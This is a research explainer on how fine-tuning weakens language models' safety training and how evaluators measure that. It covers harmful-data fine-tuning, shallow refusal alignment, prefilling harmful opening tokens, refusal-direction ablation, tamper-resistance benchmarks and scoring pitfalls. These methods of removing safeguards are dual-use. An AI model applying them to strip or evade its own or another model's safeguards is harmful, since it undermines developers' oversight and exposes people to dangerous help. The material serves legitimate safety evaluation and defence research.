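# Measuring the safety risks of fine-tuning open and closed language models

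## Fine-tuning and why it can undo safety training

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset that the user chooses. Companies use it to fit a general model to one job, such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. The same procedure can weaken or remove the model's safety training, which teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Users do this sometimes on purpose and sometimes without noticing. Researchers measure the risk by giving a model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing how often it complies.

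### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers set these numbers in stages. During pretraining, they run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Leading models now have more than a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

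Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The model has learned chemistry, programming and the methods of fraudsters, among other things, from its training text, and it has little tendency to refuse requests. Safety training adds that tendency. Developers typically train the base model to imitate good answers, including refusals, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model produces its own answers and training favours the ones people prefer. Both steps adjust the weights set during pretraining, and later training can change those weights again.

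A user who fine-tunes the finished model supplies prompts, each paired with a target answer. Training then changes the weights to minimise the sum of −log *p* over all tokens in the target answers, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token. No term in that sum measures safety. If the target answers comply with harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to comply with such requests. If the target answers only summarise meetings, any change in how often the model refuses requests is a side effect, which the user will not discover without testing for it.

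### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Where the original model has a matrix of weights *W*, the new one has *W* + Δ*W*, and Δ*W* is as large as *W* itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for very large models. They froze *W* and trained two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product serves as the change:

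*W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is far smaller than *d* or *k*, so the user trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3, LoRA at rank 4 trains 98,304 numbers instead of about 151 million. *B* starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the model the developer released. After training, the user can add *BA* to *W* to get a model of the original size and speed.

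Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 by training as few as 4.7 million parameters, compared with about 175 billion in full fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 73.4% on a test of turning questions into database queries, slightly below the fully fine-tuned model's 73.8%, but did better on a test of logical inference between sentences (91.7% against 89.5%). In another configuration, the file that stores the fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

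SiliconANGLE (2025) describes some loss of quality as a common trade-off of LoRA, but Thinking Machines found that it matched full fine-tuning of Llama and Qwen models on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could store, and in some settings it also handled large training batches less well. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which provides far more capacity than a hundred harmful examples require. Testers therefore have no good reason to expect LoRA to preserve a model's safety training just because it changes fewer parameters. Freezing the original weights doesn't protect that training either, since users get responses from a model with the combined weights *W* + *BA*.

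### Three forms of access

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A user can fine-tune it on private machines, where nobody else sees the training data, and keep the resulting weights. The developer can set legal terms but cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, this way in July 2026, with the full weights on the public repository Hugging Face. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to disable or remove the model's safety measures, but a downloaded copy still works if its owner ignores the policy. The company evidently did not rely on the policy alone, since Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists adversarial fine-tuning among the model's safety tests.

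The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through the provider's servers. Some providers also offer a fine-tuning service. In the process that *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes, the user uploads a dataset, the provider trains on its own machines, and the user gets back an address for sending requests to the new model. The provider can therefore inspect the data, keep the fine-tuned weights and end access to them. It also decides which training settings users can change. On OpenAI's service in 2023, they could change only the number of passes through the data. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve service to new training jobs. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirement dates, existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models.

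Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models mixes the two arrangements. Thinking Machines sells one such service, Tinker, which at its launch offered LoRA fine-tuning of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on the company's computing clusters, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, the company may review what customers upload and do, by software or by hand, but is not obliged to. It also promises not to train its own models on their data. The new weights are stored on the company's servers at first, but users can export them and run them elsewhere, as Tinker's documentation page *Manage Checkpoints* explains. The company can suspend or close an account at any time, which stops further training and hosted use but does not affect weights the customer has already downloaded. A customer who loses the account can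 also rent other machines and start again from the same public model.

Inkling is available both for fine-tuning on Tinker and for download, so a tester has to state both the model and the form of access tested.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat, both of which had been through extensive safety training. They fine-tuned the models on harmful requests with compliant answers, on a handful of examples that contained no harmful request but trained the model to take on an obedient role, and on popular harmless datasets. The harmless datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images.

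To score the result, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5, the worst grade.

| Training data | Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
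| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 50 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Obedient role, no harmful request (highest rate) | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | One pass through the dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | One pass through the dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | One pass through the dataset | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

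The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers used the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the fair comparison is between rates in the same row.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, weakened its safety training almost as much as using a hundred. Llama-2-7B-Chat was slightly more resistant. OpenAI's screening of training data at the time did not prevent the attacks. The results for the obedient role depended heavily on the length of training. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 7.3% in the shortest reported run and 87.3% in the longest, so testing only the shortest run would have made the model look fairly robust.

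Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, but it still raised the rate of harmful responses in all five cases. The models complied more consistently with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, a difference that an average over 11 categories does not show. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might pull against it, but their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

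In Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same researchers argued that a fine-tuning service brings the risk of a closed model close to that of an open one, so policymakers should worry less about the distinction. Their figures support this as far as the ease of the attack goes, but a company can still shut down a closed model afterwards. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while nobody can shut down the copies of Llama 2 that people fine-tuned in the same years.

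### Why refusal is easily lost

Models fine-tuned on ten examples answered most of a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 fields, including kinds of request that the training data did not contain. Ten examples cannot teach a model how to answer all of these, and Stanford HAI infers that fine-tuning mostly removes guardrails and exposes behaviour that was already there. Base models offer some support for this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on the same 330 instructions, and 68.6% of answers from Llama-2-7B and 85.4% of those from Google's Gemma-7B were harmful. For the safety-trained versions, the rates were 0% and 2.1%. Safety training had changed how the models used knowledge they had gained in pretraining.

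According to Qi and colleagues, that change is mostly at the very beginning of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A base model has learned from ordinary writing that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

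A little probability shows why training might settle for this. Write *x* for a harmful request and *h* for a harmful answer with tokens *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making its first few tokens unlikely, without changing how the model would continue after them. Training gives the model little reason to change that continuation. The example answers people write don't begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training rarely penalises what would have followed a different opening. The researchers checked this by comparing the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most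 over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers made Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

Fine-tuning on harmful data also acts on the opening tokens of a response. A safety-trained model gives very low probability to the opening tokens of a compliant answer, so −log *p* is large for those tokens and they produce large weight updates. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

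They also ran the reverse experiment, using a training objective that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same kind of harmful data then produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. This is the best evidence that the opening tokens matter causally. The constrained objective helps protect a model only when a provider controls the training, because someone with downloaded weights can use the ordinary objective.

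Shallowness is probably not the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra safety training on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Forcing the first five tokens then produced harmful content in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%, with little loss of general usefulness. But fine-tuning can still change the weights that produce these deeper refusals, and harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, though less completely in several of the tests.

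These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, but later work has found the same pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of safety training with a staged one on three models. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) stopped models partway through an answer, inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and read the models' internal activations at that point. The activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers went on, so a model can apparently carry a strong internal signal that its answer is harmful and still keep writing it.

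## Choosing the threat and the measure

Qi and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments to show that fine-tuning can break safety training at all. A company that wants to know whether its meeting-summary model still refuses dangerous requests needs different training data, and a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs a much stronger attack. Before any run, evaluators have to decide whose behaviour to imitate, what access and resources that person has, which model to compare with, and how to score the answers.

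### The threat and the claim

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit for testing open-weight models against tampering, which means any change to a model's weights or internal activations that can weaken its safeguards. It separates accidental from malicious tampering. Tampering is accidental when a developer adapts a model to a harmless task and weakens its refusals in the process. To test for this, an evaluator runs benign fine-tuning (training on harmless data with no intent to weaken safety) with the data and settings that ordinary users would choose. A malicious user tries many settings and keeps the most harmful model that still works, so one harmful training run with default settings simulates that user poorly.

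Access limits what an attacker can try. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attackers who can only plant examples in somebody else's training data, attackers who can read and change the weights, and attackers who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and see the resulting model's answers. Attackers also differ in what they know about the task, the training configuration and the defences. A test of a fine-tuning service should use only the options the service offers its customers. For a downloadable model, the evaluator should assume the attacker has full access, and testing with prompts alone is not enough. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that the worst behaviour testers find through prompts is only a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour. Testers cannot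 try every possible prompt, and someone who holds the weights can change more than the prompt.

The attacker also decides how much data and computation to use. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) repeats a recommendation from research on adversarial machine learning to double the length of the attack and check whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original test was too weak. When Hossain and colleagues gave one LoRA attack a much larger harmful dataset, its best harmfulness score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring effort directly by the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs. In its experiments, which cover prompt attacks rather than fine-tuning, this number varied up to about fivefold between kinds of harm within a single model. A success rate at a fixed number of attempts does not show this variation.

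Each tampered model's score should be compared with the untouched model's score, using the same requests, system prompt and scoring method. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, among the highest scores they recorded. It had scored 0.64 before tampering, so much of the final figure reflects the original model's weak safety training.

The evidence an evaluator needs also depends on the claim. A single successful run proves that an attack can work. Claiming that a model resists fine-tuning requires a wide search that fails, and claiming that it resists better than another model requires running the same search on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend writing down a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, the range of harmful goals the test requests represent, and the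 conditions of the attack. They developed this approach for prompt attacks and did not cover fine-tuning, but it also applies to fine-tuning if the conditions include the training data, the settings searched and the number of runs.

### Attack success rate

For *n* harmful requests, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is a request, *y*ᵢ is the model's answer, and *J* is 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. Nearly all the difficulty is in *J*.

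Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate (ASR), but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Researchers have not settled whether an answer is harmful if it does what the request asked or only if it could plausibly hurt somebody. In one example from the review, a model was asked for fake news and wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, noting that it was false. A search for refusal phrases counts that answer as a successful attack, but a human reader may well disagree.

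If the judge gives grades, the evaluator also has to pick a cutoff. On one set of answers graded from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% when they counted grades of 3 and above as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s, the rule Qi and colleagues used in 2023.

The number of tries can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that credited one attack with an ASR of 89% and a rival with 31%. The study had drawn 392 answers per request for the first attack and judged the most promising one, but had drawn a single answer per request for the rival. If a model answers a request harmfully with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* tries is

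1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama-2-7B-Chat a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no attack except a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The set's creators had measured 31% on a single try. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because some of the requests were innocuous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. An ASR for a fine-tuned model means little unless the evaluator states how many answers each request got and shows what the requests were like.

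### The StrongREJECT score

ASR gives a vague answer and a detailed one the same weight once both count as harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score that separates them. A judge model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and grades from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

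score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0. A compliant answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Evaluators usually publish the average over all requests, and an average of 0.5 can come from a model that refuses half of them and answers the rest perfectly, or from one that answers them all in a mediocre way.

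The researchers assembled 313 requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. They checked that leading models refused all of them, and chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This makes answers easy to grade and safe to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing to give fairly ordinary harmful help, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

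To compare the score with human judgement, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. On the 0-to-1 scale, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by only 0.01. Jailbreaks that stopped the model from refusing also tended to make it less capable, and its answers were often useless.

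The scorer has two versions. One is a general model such as GPT-4o-mini with written instructions, and the other is a small Gemma model that the researchers trained on the first version's scores. Across malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues got an average score of 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.76 with Gemma, so evaluators should name the version they used and not mix the two in a comparison.

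Because the score combines willingness with competence, a weak model can look safe. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, yet they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were less specific and less convincing. Publishing the three components next to the total lets readers see whether a low score comes from refusals or from weak answers.

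### The utility limit

Training that removes refusals can also damage a model's other abilities. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that maximized Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score alone, and the resulting model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, so guessing would get about 10%. A model this damaged may comply with almost any request, but few attackers would find its answers useful. It still scored well on StrongREJECT, probably because a judge model can give high scores to detailed, fluent text that is incorrect. Only three of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review measured utility.

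Hossain and colleagues therefore apply a utility limit, the largest loss of general ability that a tampered model may show and still count as a successful attack. They set it at 10% of the untouched model's score and report a constrained worst case:

*H*\* = max *H*(*a*, *s*), over all attacks *a* and settings *s* for which *U*(*a*, *s*) ≥ 0.9 × *U*₀

*H* is the tampered model's harmfulness, *U* is its ability, and *U*₀ is the untouched model's ability. For nearly every attack, the researchers ran a hyperparameter sweep, a search over training settings such as learning rate and number of steps, with 40 runs per model and attack. They discarded runs in which *U* fell more than 10% below *U*₀, kept the most harmful remaining run for each attack, and took the highest *H* across nine attacks. The 10% is relative, so Qwen3-8B, whose *U*₀ is 59%, has a floor of 53.1% rather than 49%.

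In the following invented example, the untouched model has an ability score of 0.45, which puts the floor at 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

| Run (invented) | Harmfulness | Ability | Meets the floor of 0.405? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 0.82 | 0.42 | Yes |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |

Run A is the most harmful, but it does not count because it lost more than half of the model's ability. The reported worst case is therefore 0.82, from run B. If the limit on lost ability were 5%, the floor would be 0.4275 and run B would not count either. The reported worst case would then drop to 0.60 without any change in the model.

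There is no theoretical reason to set the limit at exactly 10%. Hossain and colleagues describe it as a practical safeguard that not every attacker would impose. When they relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Someone who wants help with one narrow task may not care about the model's MMLU-Pro score, so it makes sense to publish the worst case at two or three limits.

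Evaluators also choose which test to use for a model's abilities. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions and compared the results with other tests in 28 cases where the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%. Scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those cases. Changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, were unrelated to changes on MMLU-Pro, so an evaluator worried about biology should test those skills directly.

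### Worst case or average

Some evaluators average over attacks instead of taking the maximum. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a defence called TAR, reported the average result of 26 fine-tuning attacks. On its test of weapons-related knowledge, random guessing scores 25%, and one undefended model scored 70.5%. Suppose 25 attacks left a defended model at 25% and one brought it back to 70.5%. The average would be about 27%, which looks like an almost perfect defence, although an attacker needs only the one attack that works.

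An average also depends on the list of attacks, since adding weak ones lowers it, but it does carry some information about the effort an attack takes. Hossain and colleagues report both the average and the worst case, and treat the average over malicious attacks as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, but their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. Post-training may therefore have made the model somewhat harder to attack without making it much safer from a persistent attacker.

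The maximum can only rise as the evaluator adds attacks and runs, so two worst-case results are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough. Even then, each is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. The maximum is also more likely to come from a run that scored high by luck. For accidental damage, the average and spread across datasets that customers actually use are usually more informative, because customers are not searching for the worst result.

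### Following the whole training run

The constrained worst case describes a finished model, so it leaves out how long the safeguards lasted. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue that a model that stays safe for 400 training steps before failing is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They consider an attacker who wants to restore hazardous knowledge that the developer removed, and they test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack.

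Safety at step *t* is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Capability at step *t* is the mean accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) over a run of *T* steps is

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*

Multiplying before integrating gives a model a high score only if it is safe and capable at the same time. The published values are all below 1, which implies that Dahlgren and Muhamed rescaled time so that the whole run has length 1.

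Suppose two hypothetical models have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Safety starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.3 in both, but the first model stays at 0.7 until step 400, while the second has fallen to 0.3 by step 100. Joining the six measurements with straight lines gives a TRI of about 0.40 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. Testing only the endpoints would give identical results for both.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first with 0.358, and a Llama 3 model with the TAR defence ranked last. Their paper gives the TAR model's score as 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the discussion. That model averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. The constrained worst case can hide this kind of damage. Hossain and colleagues measured a TAR model at 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version. The 10%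 limit lets the TAR model's score fall to about 16%, so a tampered version could pass while being far less capable than the undefended model. Evaluators should publish a model's starting capability as well as the drop.

The TRI is less convincing as a ranking of resistance. A model with constant safety of 0.4 and constant capability of 0.7 scores 0.28, whether it resisted the attack or had no safety left for the attack to remove. Eight of the eleven models had no tamper defence, so their scores partly reflect their initial knowledge of biology. A model that picked at random among four options would score about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, which is higher than TAR's score. Small differences are also unreliable. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training beat Llama 3.1 8B by 0.005. Dahlgren and Muhamed count that lead in the defence's favour, but in their own sensitivity test,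 changing one training setting moved Llama 3.1 8B's TRI by 0.022. The curves of safety and capability over time are probably more useful than the single number.

### Separating willingness from knowledge

TamperTest's questions measure what a model knows, while StrongREJECT mixes knowledge with willingness. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the two separately and multiply them:

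effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this product's value without safeguards minus its value with them. To measure accuracy, the researchers used WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The toolkit counts as the model's choice whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability of being the first token of its answer, so it can measure accuracy even when the model would have refused. To measure compliance, the researchers generated 1,111 open-ended dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and used the StrongREJECT scorer to decide whether each answer complied.

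They removed safeguards by harmful fine-tuning and by refusal ablation. Refusal ablation needs no training and edits the weights to suppress an internal direction associated with refusing. The table gives the biology results for harmful fine-tuning on a small dataset. The last two columns are products and differences calculated from the published figures, which are rounded.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Accuracy × compliance, before → after | Safety gap |
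|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
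| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Accuracy barely changed in nine of the ten models, which fits the earlier evidence from base models that safety training leaves knowledge intact. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with size. This is broadly right, but the gap dips at Llama-3.3-70B, which already complied with 18% of the requests, and levels off between the two largest Qwen models. The danger after fine-tuning follows size more closely than the gap does, because larger models have more knowledge.

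Qwen-2.5-0.5B shows why the gap should never be reported alone. The model had hardly any safeguards to remove, since it complied with 74% of the biology requests before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made it less compliant and less accurate, so its gap is negative. A reader who saw only the gap might think it was the most robust model in the table.

Harmful fine-tuning is not always the strongest way to remove a model's safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance reached 73% after harmful fine-tuning, 86% after training on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, and 98% after refusal ablation. Using ablation instead of harmful fine-tuning would raise the model's safety gap from 0.53 to 0.73. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that two removal methods and small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

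The product may exaggerate the danger. It assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous open-ended requests as on harmless multiple-choice questions, and it would be 0.25 for a model that complied with every request and guessed every answer. Dombrowski and colleagues also had a judge model grade answers to 100 open-ended trivia questions. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.70, although its multiple-choice accuracy had not changed. The fine-tuned model would therefore pass a 10% utility limit based on the multiple-choice questions but fail one based on the trivia questions. The ablated version scored 0.92 and would pass both. An evaluator who expects attackers to want written instructions should include at least one ability test with written answers.

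### How far harmfulness benchmarks agree

Hossain and colleagues tampered with six models in eight ways and checked whether the 48 resulting changes in StrongREJECT score matched the changes on three other harmfulness benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the changes rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with StrongREJECT |
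|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Compliance with 100 harmful requests | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap | Willingness to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval | Violations of Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, on the scale from the 2023 experiments | 0.54 |

All three correlations are positive, so a large rise in StrongREJECT is a fair sign that a model has become more harmful in other respects too, but they are too low for one benchmark to replace another. With a correlation of 0.54, the ranking by StrongREJECT accounts for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the ranking by Policy-Eval. Even for JailbreakBench, the share is only about half. The 48 cases also come from just six models, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent cases.

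Relying on one benchmark is riskier in a hyperparameter sweep, because the sweep selects the run that was most harmful on that benchmark, and another run might have been more harmful on requests about biological weapons or fraud. Running every benchmark on every run would take a lot of compute. A reasonable compromise is to search with StrongREJECT, keep several of the most harmful runs that meet the utility limit, and score those again on the benchmark closest to the claim, such as the SafetyGap requests for a claim about weapons.

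## Scoring errors and chance variation between runs

Even with a suitable benchmark and a sensible scoring rule, a safety score can be misleading. The judge may score answers incorrectly, and a second training run on the same data may produce a model that behaves differently. Fine-tuning makes both problems worse because it changes how a model writes as well as what it will say.

### Incoherent answers

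In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily. A real user trains a model for a job and keeps the version that does it best, so the researchers measured both the task performance and the safety of each version. They fine-tuned four chat models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers: school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA configurations and saved a version after each of five passes through the data (epochs). They tested these versions on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmark sets and used Llama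 Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to label the answers.

The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful, using the most accurate version for each task.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
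| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

After training on ARC, the two Qwen models got better at the task, but Llama Guard's labels made them look far more dangerous. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had started to answer safety prompts with single letters, the format of ARC's target answers. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. It also labelled an answer unsafe when a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence of a killing. Such exchanges probably differ too much from Llama Guard's training data for its labels to be reliable.

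Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the answers from one such Qwen-3-4B version as largely incoherent, but they don't report how often their models gave incoherent answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 27.0% to 48.7% is spurious. Qwen-3-4B's fall to 5.2% after fine-tuning on BoolQ may also be misleading, since one-word answers would look like a large improvement in safety if the classifier happened to pass them.

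The researchers recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a reference model (they used GPT-2) gives to token *i*. Garbled text has high perplexity. A fluent answer to some other question can have low perplexity, so this check will miss some failures.

A judge that reads both the question and the answer can catch those errors. Researchers use one to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores at least 50. Without a minimum score, the measured rate of misalignment would rise whenever the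 model became less fluent. The 50-point cutoff is a convention, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also tests 30 and 70 to see whether its ranking of models changes.

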